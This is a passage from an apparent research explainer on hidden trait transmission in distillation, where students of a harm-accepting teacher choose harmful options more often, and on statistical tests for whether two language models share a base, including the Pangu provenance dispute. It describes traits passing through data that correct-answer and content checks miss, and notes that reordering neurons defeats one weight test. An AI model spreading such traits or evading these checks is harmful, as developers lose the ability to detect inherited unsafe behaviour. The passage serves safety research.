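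Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation, in which the Qwen3 teachers only scored text that the students wrote. Granite has a different tokenizer, so they compared probabilities over the shortest stretches of text that begin and end at a token boundary in both models. For example, if one tokenizer split "unsafe" into "un" and "safe" and the other into "uns" and "afe", they compared probabilities for the whole word. The gap averaged 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite over three runs. A different tokenizer therefore does not prevent transmission either, although Granite's accuracy on science questions fell in every run.

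### Which words carry the difference

To locate the signal, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens in the two Qwen3 teachers' answers. They counted a position if the actual token was the top prediction of the teacher that generated the text but not of the other teacher. About 2% of positions met this test. They then trained new students with these positions left out of the loss. As a control, they left out the same number of randomly chosen positions instead.

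| Student | Gap with all positions | Gap without random positions | Gap without divergence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Removing divergence tokens shrank the gap by 28% in Qwen2.5-7B and 64% in Granite, relative to the control. The Granite result is convincing because the remaining gap of 9.5 points is well below the gap in any of its three ordinary runs, where nothing was removed. The Qwen2.5-7B result is weaker because one of its ordinary runs had a gap of only 18.7 points.

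In number lists, Schrodi and colleagues found little or no transfer without the divergence tokens. Here, much of the gap remained, perhaps because the definition of a divergence token excludes smaller differences. For example, one teacher might write "however" at some point 80% of the time and the other 60%. The word is both teachers' top choice, so it isn't a divergence token, but over thousands of answers it appears at different rates in their students' training data. The divergence tokens also stayed in the students' input, even though the students were not trained to predict them.

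Paraphrasing didn't remove the difference either. Each of the three original student models rewrote the Qwen3 teachers' answers, and the researchers trained all three students on each version. In all nine combinations, the student trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's rewritten answers remained significantly more cautious than the one trained on the harm-accepting teacher's.

This was a mild test, because the paraphrases stayed close to the originals. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the paraphrases, more than 90% of the words from divergence positions still appeared somewhere in the new answer. Almost two-thirds of them were divergence tokens again, compared with 6% to 12% of randomly chosen words.

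The size of the gap depended heavily on which model rewrote the answers. When Granite trained on answers rewritten by the original Granite, its gap was 7.3 points instead of 23.5. When Ministral-8B trained on its own rewriting, the gap was 3.7 points instead of 15.2. These are single runs, but they suggest that having the student's base model paraphrase the data may remove much of the teacher's influence.

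A rewriter can also add its own influence. Answers from the unmodified Qwen3-32B raised Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance by 10.3 points, but the same answers rewritten by Ministral-8B lowered it by 14.5 points. Ministral-8B itself avoids harm in only 14% of scenarios, so it probably passed on some of its lack of caution.

### Hidden transmission or ordinary imitation

The answers are correct solutions to science questions, so they seem unrelated to the trait, as hidden trait transmission requires. The 40 most frequent divergence tokens for each teacher are mostly function words, punctuation and formatting, and none refers to harm or safety.

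The rarer divergence tokens make this less clear. Tang and Yen list the ten words that differ most between the teachers, five for each. Six of them also occur in the sentence endings that the same teacher had learned. The harm-accepting teacher's words include "round" and "spread", and it had learned to "round the risk down" and to treat "spread harm" as lighter. The harm-avoiding teacher's words include "hold", "outcome" and "alone", which all occur in its cautious endings. Each teacher had seen each of its 22 sentences at least 24 times, so both seem to have used some of that vocabulary in their science answers.

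Words such as "round" show that the answers still carry traces of the text that created the trait, although a reader who saw "round" in a physics solution would not think of accepting injuries. Number lists could not carry these traces so directly. A student might learn to reason in terms of rounding down and then apply that to a decision about risk.

The students may also have learned a style of answering that happens to affect ManagerBench scores. In an early pilot, the researchers trained a model to give short agree-or-disagree answers to statements unrelated to safety or personality. This increased harmful choices by 68% as much as training on statements chosen to create the trait, or 59% as much when the model reasoned before choosing. The researchers therefore changed their training method, and the final control teachers showed no significant shift in harm avoidance. However, they didn't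 train any students on the control teachers' answers, so style may still have affected the students.

One pair of Granite answers shows how closely style and judgement can be linked. Both students consider a delivery system that would halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians, and they identify the same risks. The harm-accepting teacher's student accepts the risk, partly because other organisations already do. The other student sets out pros and cons under headings, puts ethical responsibility first and decides against the system. A student could learn either way of deciding from ordinary worked solutions.

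The size of the effect also suggests imitation. Granite's choices differed by about 20 points on average after training on fewer than 7,000 answers, whereas a million number lists from Qwen shifted Llama's animal preference by only a few points. The comparison is rough because the traits and tests are different. But accidental links between words and traits vary from model to model, so a signal that depended on them alone would probably have a smaller effect in another model family. Imitation does not explain the near-zero result from Mistral to Granite as easily, because Granite should have learned at least a little if the Mistral teachers' judgement was visible in their answers.

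The students most likely imitated mainly faint but readable differences in wording and judgement, perhaps with some hidden transmission as well. The risk to a developer is similar either way, because neither checking for correct answers nor searching for harmful content would have caught the problem. DeepSeek's six students had far more opportunity to pick up such differences from their teacher, because they trained on more than 100 times as many examples. Those examples averaged over 5,000 tokens each, while the answers in this study were limited to 1,024 or 1,536 tokens.

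Researchers could separate the two explanations by making harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers from both Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then training fresh copies of both models on each teacher's answers. Readable differences in the answers should affect both students to a similar degree, whereas hidden signals should affect the student that shares the teacher's base much more. The same teachers could also write number lists, which leave almost no room for style or judgement. If students of the two kinds of teacher still differed after training on numbers, but only when they shared their teacher's base, imitation would be the better explanation for the transfer between different companies' models.

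## How to tell whether two models share a base when developers do not say

Alibaba hasn't named the checkpoint that QwQ-32B started from, but it has published the model's weights, so outsiders can test the most likely candidate. They have much less evidence for a closed model such as GPT-5.5.

The shared-initialization condition concerns whether model B descends from model A's weights. People who investigate a model's origins often confuse this with whether B trained on A's outputs. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, descends from Alibaba's weights but trained on text from DeepSeek. Much of the evidence that people cite for descent, such as similar answers or a model that gives another model's name as its own, could come from training on outputs alone.

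### Model cards, configuration files and tokenizers

A developer's statement about a model's base is usually the best documentary evidence, but documentation can be wrong or incomplete. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found strong evidence that Pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the version of its dataset that included duplicates, despite its name and documentation. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, could not tell from Alibaba's technical report whether Qwen2.5-7B is a further-trained Qwen2-7B.

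Some licences require disclosure. Meta's terms require companies that use Llama 3 in a product to display a notice saying so. The notice identifies the model family but not the checkpoint, and a company that ignores the terms won't display it.

A model's configuration file lists its dimensions, such as its number of layers. Two models with different dimensions can't have started from identical weights, but one may still have been built from the other. SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers, for example, and its developers built it from the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. Matching dimensions are only weak evidence of a shared base, because developers reuse designs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) lists six models with the same Llama-7B architecture that developers trained separately from scratch.

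Developers also reuse tokenizers, as Google did with Gemini and Gemma 2, so a shared tokenizer is weak evidence of a shared base. Models with different tokenizers can also share a base. Zhang and Goldstein discarded Qwen2.5-0.5B's embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token, then gave the model another tokenizer and continued its pretraining. All its other weights still came from Qwen.

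### A statistical test on the weights

A researcher who has both models' weights can calculate how unlikely their resemblance would be if the models were unrelated. Zhu and colleagues base their test on the order of a model's neurons, which is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a feed-forward block, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the model's outputs. The random starting weights determine which neuron ends up where, and ordinary training doesn't favour one position over another. Two models that started from the same weights therefore tend to have similar neurons in the same positions.

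The null hypothesis is that the weights of A and B are statistically independent, as they are when the models start from separate random initializations. The test has four steps.

1. Measure how closely A's weights match B's, position by position.
2. Put A's neurons in a random order and measure the match again.
3. Repeat step 2 *T* times, and let *k* be the number of reordered copies that match B at least as well as the original A does.
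4. Report the p-value (1 + *k*)/(*T* + 1).

If the null hypothesis is true, every order of A's neurons is equally likely, so the original is no more likely to rank first than any reordered copy. The chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less is then at most 1%, whatever data the models trained on.

In a small example, each model has four neurons with one incoming weight each.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Squared distance from A |
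|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1.8 | −0.9 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 0.10 |
| B, reordered | 0.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 | −0.9 | 35.40 |

Four neurons have only 24 possible orders, so we can try them all. No other order of A's neurons gets closer to B than 2.70. The original order ranks first, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. Real blocks have thousands of neurons, so their p-values can be far smaller.

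The bottom row shows how a developer could defeat the test by reordering B's neurons. The reordered B gives exactly the same outputs as B, but every other order of A's neurons now matches it better than A's original order does, so the p-value is 24/24, or 1.

A low p-value in this test is evidence of descent, not of training on another model's outputs. Reordering A's neurons doesn't change A's outputs, so a student with its own starting weights can't learn their order from A's text or probabilities. Zhu and colleagues therefore count a distilled student as independent of its teacher if the two started from different random weights.

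The researchers also use a faster version of the test, which can reach very small p-values without millions of reorderings. It pairs each neuron in A with its closest counterpart in B and checks whether the paired neurons are in the same positions. They tested 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. The p-values were close to zero for all 69 related pairs. One of these pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion more tokens. A test on larger models linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2 70B.

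To check for false positives, Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same dataset from different random weights. They ran four tests at each of four checkpoints. Only one of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

A positive result doesn't show how closely two models are related. Zhu and colleagues can't distinguish a parent and its fine-tune from two fine-tunes of a common ancestor. Zhang and Goldstein's definition of related weights includes models that share only the random weights they had before pretraining. In the Pythia experiments, sharing only those weights gave much weaker transfer than sharing a finished model.

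### Fingerprints that survive reordering, pruning and a new tokenizer

Zhu and colleagues designed another test for models whose neurons or dimensions may have changed. In many language models, each feed-forward neuron has two sets of incoming weights, and the block multiplies their results. The researchers match the two models' neurons by their responses through one set, then through the other, and check whether the matchings agree. Reordering the neurons moves both sets together, so the matchings still agree. This test has no guaranteed p-value, but its output behaved like one on the 141 unrelated Llama-7B pairs. It still linked a fine-tune to Llama 2 when the researchers retrained any one of the fine-tune's feed-forward blocks from scratch.

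Meta's account of Llama 3.2 doesn't say which layers of Llama 3.1 8B it kept when making the 3B model, but the same test shows which ones it probably kept. In the first layer, the 8,192 remaining neurons appear to come from all over the original 14,336.

Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, starts with the embeddings. It finds the rotation that best aligns two models' embeddings for the tokens they share, and then the reordering of channels that comes closest to this rotation. If *c* measures how close they are, on a scale that reaches *n* for a model with *n* channels, the p-value is at most about

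*n*! × exp(−*c*²/2)

Qwen2.5-0.5B has 896 channels. After the researchers trained it with the new tokenizer for 1.64 billion tokens, *c* was 94.5. At that value the formula gives a number above 1, which is no evidence of a shared base. After 12.05 billion tokens, *c* was 325.9 and the p-value was about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The new embeddings started as zeros, but training them alongside Qwen's inherited layers aligned them with the old ones.

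Zhang and Goldstein compared MDIR with four other methods on LeaFBench, a benchmark for detecting related models. One method compares gradients, REEF compares activations, and HuRef and PDF compare weights.

| Method | Accuracy | Related pairs found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| REEF | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| PDF | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MDIR | 100% | 100% |

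MDIR's designers reported its perfect score themselves, and their benchmark has no pruned or upscaled models, which can be harder to recognise. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), one similarity score, PCS, fell almost to zero after pruning, and another, ICS, stayed below 0.58 in every case. Reordering seems easier to handle. *FNF* (2026) reports a fingerprint that still identified models' shared origin after the researchers permuted and rescaled the weights.

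### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

PDF was at the centre of a public dispute in July 2025. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, its developers, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model by converting Alibaba's dense Qwen2.5-14B model into a mixture of experts and training it further, instead of training Pangu from scratch.

Their fingerprint uses the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four attention matrices in every layer. This gives four curves across the model's layers, which the researchers rescale and correlate with another model's curves. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.927. Among twelve models from various families, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The fingerprint was still detectable in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba is known to have converted from a dense model.

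Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation, saying it had not made the model by further training another company's model and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

The correlation suggests a shared base but doesn't prove it. It reduces the millions of weights in each matrix to a single number, and some pairs within the Qwen family also reached about 0.9. Yoon and colleagues report no comparison between models trained with the same recipe from different random weights, which would show how similar the curves can be without a shared base. PDF's high score on LeaFBench supports the accusation, but the benchmark includes no upscaled models, so the score is weak evidence in this case.

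Pangu's tokenizer differs from Qwen's, but the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B shows that this doesn't rule out a shared base. Zhang and Goldstein later included Pangu in a comparison of 25 models and listed it as "of unclear origin". Since Huawei released the weights, a test that matches individual neurons or channels could give much stronger evidence than the curves. A Pangu student trained on Qwen2.5-14B's text would have weights partly inherited from its teacher if the accusers are right, but would belong to an unrelated family if Huawei is right.

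### Tests that need only a model's outputs

An investigator can compare a closed model's answers or token probabilities with those of a suspected relative, but this is unreliable. Zhu and colleagues measured how far several models' next-token probabilities diverged from Llama 2's. CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, diverged more than the original Llama, which doesn't share Llama 2's starting weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues likewise found that separate models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

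A rare ability that two models share is stronger evidence of a common base. Zhang and Goldstein mention that investigators linked Llama3-V to a MiniCPM model by asking questions about ancient Chinese oracle bone inscriptions. But a model could also acquire such an ability by training on another model's answers, so sharing one doesn't prove that either model descends from the other.

Kuditipudi and colleagues' test uses the random order of a model's pretraining data. Models retain recent examples slightly better than older ones, and their fine-tunes inherit this pattern. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the original model's shuffled training run.

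The researchers measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each of many training examples. They divide it by the probability from an unrelated reference model, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Then they calculate the rank correlation between this ratio and the example's position in the training order. Under the null hypothesis, the correlation differs from zero only by chance.

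The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become statistically significant over enough text. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for 25 of 29 Pythia fine-tunes. The other four were all of the smallest size tested, and fine-tuning had made three of them much worse at predicting ordinary text. All 12 OLMo derivatives had p-values below 10⁻⁴. The test still detected a trace of one OLMo model's first pass through the data after 2.3 trillion more tokens of pretraining. The test can also work when the suspect model returns only text, because an investigator can estimate the probabilities from its responses.

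If the investigator has only a sample of text and can't query the model, one version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs far fewer, but requires repeating the end of the original pretraining run with the data in different orders. This second version gave a median p-value of about 0.001 with 640 tokens from a 7B OLMo model, though results varied widely between samples.

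All these tests require the original training data in its original order, which few developers publish. OpenAI could test a suspected copy of GPT-4o this way, but outsiders couldn't. A low p-value from these tests is also less specific to descent than one from a test based on the order of neurons, because a model's outputs can carry traces of its training order, as the text-only tests show. A student trained on those outputs therefore isn't strictly independent of the training run. The trace would presumably be fainter in such a student than in a fine-tune, but Kuditipudi and colleagues' main results concern models that share weights.

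### Hidden trait transmission as a test of kinship

Hidden trait transmission could be used to test for a shared base when a developer offers fine-tuning but reveals neither weights nor training data. An investigator would repeat the owl experiment with model A as the teacher and model B as the student. If B acquired the trait and a control student didn't, the two models might share a base. The transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o is consistent with the little that is public about their lineage.

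This test seemed more decisive before researchers found transfer between models with different weights. In the Pythia experiments, 97% of students with the same base as their teacher beat every control, but so did 19% of students that shared neither random starting weights nor data order. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that A and B have the same base, and B then beats every control in one run. If the Pythia rates apply, the probability rises to

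(0.1 × 0.97) / (0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.19) = 36%

Repeating the experiment may help less than expected, because some unrelated pairs transfer much better than others and might do so every time. A large gain is more convincing than a small one. The investigator should also use sampled numbers rather than A's token probabilities, which can reveal a preference directly.

Training B on A's outputs for long enough that it behaves like A might also produce a false positive, though this kind of transfer has so far appeared only in the digit classifier.

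A negative result means little unless each model can pass the trait to copies of itself, a condition Cloud and colleagues also imposed. Using GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B, they tested preferences for six animals in 48 runs with Qwen as the student and 18 with Qwen as the teacher. An investigator would need to run the same checks on both models with the same fine-tuning method, because full fine-tuning on a small dataset can suppress transfer.

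### How specific the numbers are to one model

The kinship test works best if a model's links between numbers and traits are specific to its weights. Long and Paulo measured these links using random numbers and no teacher. They first trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 19,990 number prompts with random replies, then used gradients to score each number in the replies for and against a particular animal. Finally, they started again from the original model and trained it on the same replies, but left 27% of the numbers out of the loss.

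When the researchers left out the numbers that pushed hardest away from elephants, the model named the elephant in 80% of its answers, compared with 17% before any training. When they left out the numbers that pushed hardest towards elephants, the rate fell almost to zero. Leaving out random numbers made little difference. The rate rose steadily from 1% to 50% as they left out one tenth of the ranking at a time, from the most pro-elephant to the most anti-elephant, so the effect didn't depend on just a few numbers.

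The most effective numbers differ even between training runs of the same recipe, so strong transfer through numbers is better evidence of shared weights than of a shared recipe. False positives are still possible because two models' links can overlap by chance.

The links may also change as a model trains, which would make distant relatives hard to detect. Long and Paulo calculated their main rankings after the model was trained for one epoch on random numbers. Rankings from the original model worked much less well, raising the elephant rate to only about 25% to 28%. If so little training can change the ranking that much, two descendants of one base could lose many of their common links during separate post-training. But the original model's rankings may have worked less well only because its gradient estimates were less accurate.

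Researchers could calibrate the transfer test on models whose descent is already known. Llama 2, CodeLlama and Llemma would suit this well because they form a documented chain with the same architecture and increasing amounts of further training. If a preference passed from Llama 2 to CodeLlama but not to Llemma, and each model could still pass it to its own copies, the result would suggest how much separate training two models can undergo before the test fails to detect their shared base.
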